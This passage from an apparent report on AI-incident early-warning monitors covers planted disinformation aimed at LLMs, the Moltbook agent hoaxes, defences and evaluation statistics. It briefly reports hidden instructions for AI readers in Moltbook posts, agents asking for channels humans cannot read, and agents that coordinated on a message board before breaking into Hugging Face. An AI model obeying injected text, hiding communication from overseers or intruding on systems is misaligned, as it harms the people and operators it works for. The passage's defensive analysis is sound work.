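The choice of questions probably explains much of the range. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately picked topics that few sources other than Kremlin-aligned sites had covered. When Mistral Large was asked eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

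For ordinary chatbot users, the low figures are the better guide. An early warning system is closer to GDI's case, because the first report of a precursor is by definition on a topic with little coverage. A model that searches the web to confirm that report may find only planted pages. The monitor should use such a search to find people to phone, and should leave the signal unconfirmed if there is no independent coverage.

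Other campaigns target human checkers. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* describes a pro-Russian campaign that sent fabricated material to more than 800 organisations, many of them news outlets, and asked them to verify it. In a later report, CheckFirst counted over 700 emails and nearly 600 pieces of false content from September 2024 onwards, impersonating more than 180 people and institutions. Checkers who published a rebuttal gave the fake a wider audience. The pressure seems to have eased in southeastern Europe, where fact-checkers called the campaign "still active, no longer overloading" in the title of SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*.

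### The uprising on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents declared humanity obsolete and asked for channels that humans could not read. A monitor for AI misbehaviour would have flagged many of them.

A researcher traced two of the three most viral Moltbook screenshots about private communication to people marketing messaging apps, and found that the third showed a post that did not exist (Kahn, 2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). Security researchers also found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and that people could post as any agent.

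*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses posting times to try to distinguish agents' own posts from those that people had prompted. Agents on Moltbook wake on a schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to judge, 15.3% were regular and 54.8% were so irregular that Li classed them as human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena Li studied began with a clearly autonomous agent. But irregular timing is indirect evidence, and agents with irregular timing were no more likely to post promotional content. The method also can't identify a person who prompts an agent on a regular schedule.

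Some stories of agents conspiring on message boards are true. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face six months later had been communicating on a message board. What agents say about rebellion is weak evidence either way, so a monitor should put more weight on records of what they did.

### Hoaxes and official silence in disease reporting

Disease monitors encounter both invented and concealed outbreaks. In October 2014 the fake-news site National Report published a false story that officials had quarantined the town of Purdon, Texas, after a family of five caught Ebola. A call to the county health department could expose a story like that, since local officials would want to correct it.

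Calling officials works much less well when they are hiding an outbreak. On 10 February 2003 ProMED posted a reader's question about a chat-room rumour that people were dying in Guangzhou, China, and that hospitals there had closed. The next day, WHO received an official report of about 300 cases of what became known as SARS, some three months after the first cases. Beijing's authorities then understated their case numbers until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that hospitals were treating far more patients. On 20 April the city's official count rose from 37 to 339.

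A denial is informative only if officials would have been less likely to issue it during a real outbreak than when there was none. A reader of ProMED's conflicting posts on plague in Irkutsk would have to judge whether this was true of the Russian authorities, and an analyst would have to do the same for an AI company that denies an incident.

Governments can also silence the people who report. On 30 December 2019, the day GPHIN and ProMED found news of the Wuhan outbreak, the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang warned fellow doctors about it in a private chat group. The police reprimanded him a few days later for spreading false statements.

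The International Health Regulations, revised after SARS and in effect since 2007, let WHO take account of unofficial reports and require a government to give a first reply within 24 hours when WHO asks it to verify one. A private AI monitor has no such power over companies, so it needs agreements with them in advance and contacts who don't depend on them.

### Defences and what they cost

Counting independent origins instead of articles is the best place to start. Under that rule, the Pravda network's 150 sites would together count as one origin for each claim they copy, and the eleven articles on the bridge would count as one. Tracing origins takes time, though, and a mistake could merge reports from two real witnesses who happened to use similar words.

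Provenance checks establish where a picture or document first appeared and whether the supposed publisher published it. Trying to open the original would have shown that the Moltbook post did not exist, and looking at Bloomberg's own site would have shown that Bloomberg Feed was an impostor. Some cameras and editing programs attach a signed record of a picture's history. A valid record is useful evidence, but a missing one means little because most genuine phone pictures have none.

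Limiting the number of reports per source stops one account from filling the queue. On Moltbook, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the platform intervened, after which their share fell to 0.5%. A forger can get around the limit by using many accounts, as curl's banned reporters did. A strict limit would also block a local reporter's tenth update on a real disaster, so it should apply only to reports of new events.

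The software also has to treat every report as data and never as instructions. One analysis that Kahn cites found hidden instructions for AI readers in 2.6% of Moltbook posts. The model that reads reports should be able to return only a score, a category and a quotation, with no power to send an alert, delete an item or change a setting. An attacker might still distort the score of one report but could not make the model act on other reports. The drawback is that the model can't phone around or search for corroboration itself. A separate program can do the searching, with a person approving any step that affects someone outside.

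A small protected channel would let known contacts reach analysts during a flood of reports. Utilities, AI developers and verified insiders could have a phone number and a login for sending reports that analysts check first. If 100 utilities each used the channel twice a year, they would add fewer than four reports a week. Strangers can't use it, and its reports still need confirmation because someone could steal a login.

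Random human checks help analysts notice an attack. If they read 50 flags chosen at random from the 600, which takes about four hours, they would expect to find about 42 planted ones and could estimate the planted share to within about ten percentage points. A forger also can't predict which items a person will read. Sampling the discarded clusters is worthwhile mainly for spotting new kinds of fakes, because checking twenty a day would have only about a 0.2% chance per year of finding the one precursor that the example monitor's filter misses.

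### The case for and against trusted-source lists

Monitoring only a list of trusted sources seems the simplest defence. At the Robert Koch Institute, 56 sources yielded nearly as many signals as a thousand. A forger would have to get a story past the editors of an established outlet instead of just opening an account. Analysts would also spend their time on reports that somebody had already checked.

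However, first reports often come from people whom no list would include. The SARS rumour reached ProMED second-hand from a chat room, and Li Wenliang sent his warning to colleagues. A utility worker who sees an agent stop the pumps may post anonymously for fear of being sacked. Established outlets may report such events later, but by then the monitor has lost much of its lead time. A list also favours countries and languages with large news industries.

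Trusted sources can carry planted material too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia and in X's Community Notes, which users write to correct misleading posts. When GDI excluded 191 known bad sites from Claude's searches, the sites appeared in 1 of 34 matched answers instead of 30, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claims hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

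A list can set the reading order without deciding what gets discarded. Suppose, as before, that a short list carries eight of the ten yearly precursors and produces four flags a day, and that the forger has not managed to plant anything in it. With 600 flags a day and time to read 288, the results would be:

| Policy during the flood | Flags read a day | Real precursors read a year |
|---|---|---|
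| Read flags at random | 288 | 4.3 |
| Read only trusted sources | 4 | 7.2 |
| Read trusted sources first, then a random choice of the rest | 288 | 8.1 |

During a flood, reading only trusted sources works better than reading at random, but in normal times it would miss 1.8 of the 9 precursors that the software flags each year. Reading trusted sources first keeps most of the benefit in both situations. The analysts may want to keep the order private, since a forger who knew which outlets came first would know which ones to impersonate.

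## Testing a system whose target event almost never happens

The operator of the example monitor can learn within months how often its alerts are right, because analysts check every one. Learning how many precursors the monitor misses takes far longer, because only ten occur in a year.

### Which numbers arrive quickly

When Martín-Sánchez and colleagues evaluated disease monitoring at the Robert Koch Institute, they graded 12 qualities of a surveillance system by how easily they could measure each. They rated positive predictive value easy and sensitivity harder. They rated the share of articles that were hoaxes among the hardest and left it out of the evaluation.

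Measuring PPV can quickly reveal a bad design. With the shared mistake described earlier, the example monitor passes about 48 signals a quarter, of which about two are real. If its three checks were independent, it would pass about three signals a quarter, a difference large enough to see within one quarter.

Sensitivity is different. Suppose the operator somehow knows that ten precursors occurred last year and that the monitor caught nine. The Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives a 95% interval for the true sensitivity:

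interval = (s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the share caught (0.9), n is the number of events (10) and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 60% to 98%, so the monitor's true miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Even if it had caught all ten, its miss rate could still be as high as about 30%, by the rule of three. After ten years, with 90 of 100 precursors caught, the interval would narrow to 83–94%, but the sources, the models and the precursors would all have changed by then.

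Operators therefore need substitutes for waiting. Each has a weakness, and some can make a monitor look much better than it is.

### Reading what the software threw away

The most direct way to look for misses is to grade a random sample of discarded clusters by hand, but this will almost never turn up a precursor. If someone read 3,000 of the year's 3.6 million discards and found none, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three would still be 3,600 missed precursors.

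The method works better for more common events. Suppose the monitor also records smaller AI incidents and finds 20 a day. A grader reads 2,000 randomly chosen discarded clusters and finds two more incidents, a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the monitor misses about ten incidents among the 9,900 clusters discarded each day, so its sensitivity to small incidents is about 67%. The Wilson interval for two finds in 2,000 gives a sensitivity range of 36% to 88%. This is still a useful result for about 33 hours of reading, at a minute per cluster.

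Graders make mistakes too, and because incidents are so rare, their false finds can outnumber the real ones, just as the software's false alarms can. A grader who wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless discards as incidents will produce ten false finds alongside the two real ones, making the estimate of missed incidents six times too high. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's two reviewers agreed only weakly on severity, so a second person should recheck every find. The operator should also mix flagged clusters into the sample without identifying them, since people who know they are reading discards will expect to find nothing.

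The result may not carry over to precursors, which may be easier to detect than small incidents because they are more dramatic, or harder because they are stranger.

### Estimating what two monitors both missed

A second monitor run by someone else gives another way to count misses. Suppose monitor A finds 40 incidents in a year, monitor B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. B found 20 of A's 40, which suggests that B catches half of all incidents. If B's 30 are half of the total, the total is 60:

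total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the monitors found 50 of an estimated 60, so both missed about ten, and A's estimated sensitivity is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Sampling error alone puts the total between 50 and 70. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The calculation assumes that B is equally likely to catch an incident whether or not A does. This assumption fails when both monitors use the same newspapers. Suppose 100 incidents happened, but only 60 reached the English-language press, the only source either monitor uses. The lists and the estimate of 60 would not change, but A's true sensitivity would be 40%. Shared sources inflate the overlap, so the calculation underestimates the total number of incidents and overestimates both monitors' sensitivity. The same bias occurs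 when monitors copy signals from each other, as several disease systems do.

If the two operators specialise, for example with one reading mostly Japanese and the other mostly German, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high. Shared blind spots, which make the estimate too low, are probably more common, so an operator should treat the estimated total as a minimum. The two operators also have to use the same definition and match their lists by hand, because one incident recorded under two names would be counted as two incidents.

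### Replaying past incidents

An operator can also feed the monitor old news and see whether it would have flagged an incident in time. To replay the break-in at Hugging Face, the operator would collect everything the monitor's sources carried in the weeks around it, present the clusters in their original order and record when the monitor first flagged one. The test must include the harmless clusters from those weeks to measure false alarms. GPHIN's analysts did something similar by hand when they searched their archive for earlier signs of COVID-19.

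Replays have a serious flaw when a language model reads the reports, because the model may have learned during training how the incident ended. It could give a vague early report a high score because it recognises the company's name. *TEMPO* (2026) points out that general knowledge of later events is enough to inflate the model's accuracy, even if it reproduces no text from memory.

Telling the model to ignore facts from after the cut-off date works poorly. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such prompts fail because models can't reliably date what they know. Its alternative breaks the model's reasoning into separate claims, traces each to a date and counts only verified claims towards the answer. *TEMPO* instead trains the model to choose its evidence according to the cut-off date, on the view that the model doesn't need to forget later facts as long as it doesn't use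 them.

The leak can also come from outside the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes two routes:

- Testers choose the questions with hindsight. News covers things that happened and rarely mentions things that unsurprisingly didn't, so a test built from news reports hints at its own answers. A replay set made up of famous incidents has the same fault. The operator should instead take every candidate signal from a given month, including those that came to nothing.
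- Search engines let later information through their date limits. In one example, a search result explained the mechanics of the US Electoral College, which mattered to the question only because of the events of 6 January 2021. A monitor that searches the web for corroboration should therefore use a stored archive during a replay.

The cleanest replay uses only incidents that happened after the model's training ended. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares questions that resolved before that date with questions that resolved after it. It defines leakage as the average amount by which a test on past events understates the model's true error. Because the later questions may be harder, the method adjusts for difficulty using a measure that doesn't depend on the model, such as a crowd's forecasts at the time. It also allows for uncertainty about when training ended.

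Suppose the example monitor flags 18 of 20 incidents from before its model's cut-off and 13 of 20 from after it. The operator should report 65% rather than 90% or the pooled 78%. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so it does not prove leakage, but 65% is the safer figure either way. Each new model has a later cut-off, which contaminates some previously clean incidents, so the operator has to keep adding recent ones.

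Hindsight can also bias a test through its definitions. If the designers read about the Hugging Face incident and then widen "precursor" to include break-ins by AI agents, a replay will count that incident as a hit for a definition written to fit it. The operator should date every version of the definition and score each incident under the version in force when it happened.

### Planting test signals

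A planted signal is an invented report that the operator puts into the monitor's input to see whether the monitor catches it. Planted signals test the whole chain, including the analysts, and the operator can make as many as it likes. If the monitor catches 45 of 50, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate is 79–96%, far narrower than any interval based on ten real precursors could be.

Planted test reports measure a system's sensitivity only to the kinds of reports its operator could imagine. Those written by a language model may be especially easy for a similar model to detect. Basing them on the first vague reports of real incidents makes the test harder and fairer.

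Test data can also get into live systems, as it did in November 1979, when simulated missiles appeared on screens at American command posts. Every planted test case therefore needs a tag that the model and the analyst can't see, and the software that sends alerts should block anything that carries it. The operator must never post planted cases on the public web, where other monitors would pick them up. If an analyst calls a real water utility about pumps invented for a test, the utility's staff may start an emergency procedure, so a colleague who knows about the test should intercept the call.

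Plants may also change how analysts treat real signals. If the software flags 45 plants and nine real precursors in a year, 83% of the convincing signals on an analyst's screen are tests. An analyst who knew this might hesitate to wake anyone at 3 a.m. The operator can reduce this risk by telling analysts that a signal was a plant only after they have carried out every step up to the outgoing alert. But a weekly plant may also help analysts stay attentive by giving them something to find.

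### Scoring stated probabilities

An alert that gives a 40% chance of AI involvement is neither right nor wrong by itself. The Brier score, the measure Sentinel uses for its forecasts, averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome. Suppose the monitor sends four alerts:

| Stated probability | AI involved? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
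| 40% | No | 0.16 |
| 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.57 / 4, or about 0.14. The operator needs a simple baseline to judge it against. About 44% of the monitor's alerts concern real precursors, and a forecaster who said 44% every time would have scored 0.25 on these four. The monitor's score is 44% lower, which suggests that its probabilities carried information, but four alerts are far too few to be sure.

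The Brier score barely registers differences between small probabilities, even when those differences matter to recipients. A utility that should disconnect its agent at a 0.25% risk would act on a warning of 2% and ignore one of 0.2%, yet if nothing happens, the two warnings score 0.0004 and 0.000004, which are practically the same. A better check is to count how many warnings come true. If 16 alerts a year each tell 50 utilities that their risk is 2%, about 16 of those 800 warnings should come true if no utility acts on them. If only one or two do, the monitor is overstating the risk roughly tenfold.

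### The PHP emergency of October 2026

All of these methods need someone to decide afterwards whether an event was real, which is hardest when people acted on the warning. On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two flaws, called PHP2Shell, that could let attackers run commands on web servers. PHP runs about 70% of websites. Security researchers had used AI to help build a working attack and reported it months earlier, which gave the foundation time to get fixes to the largest hosting companies first. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, had expected a wave of mass hacking, which didn't come.

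Some of the precautions were expensive. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that banks and airlines in Japan took services offline. By 22 October, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempted attacks, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen one succeed.

The record of successful attacks then changed several times in a week. On 23 October Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws. It later withdrew the claim because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). On 26 October SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain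 elusive* reported successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers, and warned that others might have gone unreported.

*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that three days later the security company Dream described 24 compromised firewalls, including two servers that seemed to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation. Most of those attacks took place on 23 and 24 October. If Dream is right, anyone who closed the case on 26 October because there were "no real victims" made a mistake.

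Sources disagree even about when exploitation began, though the two cited here both put the first attempts before the public warning. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates them to 17 October, four days before the fixes. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers, recorded none until about five hours before the flaws became public (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026).

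The end date is no clearer. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reports that another flaw reopened the same route of attack in late November. On 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted.

### Why a quiet outcome settles so little

At least two explanations fit the absence of mass hacking. The warning may have been right and the early fixes may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been too hard to exploit for a disaster to happen so soon, even without the fixes. Whittaker gives some credit to both explanations.

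Suppose a forecaster thought on 20 October that there was a 30% chance of mass hacking if nobody acted, and that early fixes would prevent it four times out of five. With those fixes made, the chance of a quiet outcome would be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7, or 94%. After a quiet outcome, the chance that the danger had been real would be 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26%, only slightly below the original 30%. If nobody had acted, a quiet outcome would have lowered it to zero. The better the response works, the less we can learn about the warning from a quiet outcome.

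Servers that nobody fixed are more informative because they show what happened without the response. GreyNoise's decoys recorded 209,276 attempted attacks by 28 October, and two succeeded (about one in 100,000), both by the same attacker. But Dream's attacker, who had written a version for one make of firewall, got into 24 of the 240 on a target list. Crude mass attacks would probably have failed that week even against unprotected servers, while skilled attackers could have done considerable damage. This could change, as another security firm says it has an unreleased attack that works on standard server set-ups, according to SC Media UK.

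This evidence doesn't justify calling the whole episode a false alarm or a success, partly because people took very different actions. If installing the fix costs a company $2,000 and a break-in would cost it $1 million, the fix is worth installing if the risk of a break-in is at least 0.2%. Taking services offline for a day at a cost of $500,000 is worth it only if the risk is at least 50%. Installing the fix was almost certainly right for most companies, but going offline may have been wrong for some of them.

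A record made before the fixes came out would have allowed a fairer judgement:

| Entry | What it might have said on 20 October |
|---|---|
| Event | Attackers run commands on at least 10,000 servers through these flaws |
| Dates for judging | 30 days and 180 days after publication |
| Probability if nobody acts | 30% |
| Probability if large hosts install fixes first | 6% |
| Evidence | Decoy servers, and reports from two named firms that investigate break-ins |
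| Actions advised | Install the fix at once; go offline only if the fix is impossible |

The operator can score the 6% directly, because that situation occurred. It can check the 30% only indirectly, using machines without the fix. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, told Politico that planners had expected attackers to move much faster. If the planners had written down how many break-ins they expected by the second day, anyone could have measured how wrong they were.

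The 180-day date matters because a verdict can reverse. In 2024 researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP, concluded that nobody could exploit them and left them unfixed. At that point, an alarm about the bugs would have been scored as false and silence as correct. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) covers the reassessment that followed.

### A checklist for an outside auditor

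| Ask the operator for | Be concerned if |
|---|---|
| The definition of the target event, with the date of every change | A change followed a famous incident and improved the old scores |
| Yearly counts of flags, signals and alerts, and the formula behind each rate | The operator quotes only "accuracy" or an undefined "false alarm rate" |
| PPV for the last quarter at each step | The figure covers the software but not the alerts it led to |
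| The number of real events behind the sensitivity figure, with an interval | The figure comes from ten events and has no interval |
| The latest sample of discarded items and how often the graders agreed | Nobody has read any discards, or the graders knew what they were reading |
| The overlap with another monitor and a list of shared sources | Both monitors depend on the same news feed |
| Replay results before and after the model's training cut-off | Every replayed incident is older than the model |
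| The log of planted signals | Analysts knew the dates, or nothing blocks a plant from going out as an alert |
| Every probability the monitor has issued, with its outcome | The list leaves out withdrawn alerts or "unresolved" cases |
| Forecasts made before major responses, including the expected result of acting | Someone wrote the explanation after the outcome was known |
| The weekly number of items from each source | A source went silent and nobody noticed |
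| Alerts that analysts proposed and managers refused, with reasons | There is no such log |

The auditor should pick a few flags, discards and alerts from the full log, instead of accepting the operator's examples, and follow each one through the chain. It is also worth planting one signal without telling the analysts, say at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and recording how long it takes someone to pick up the phone.
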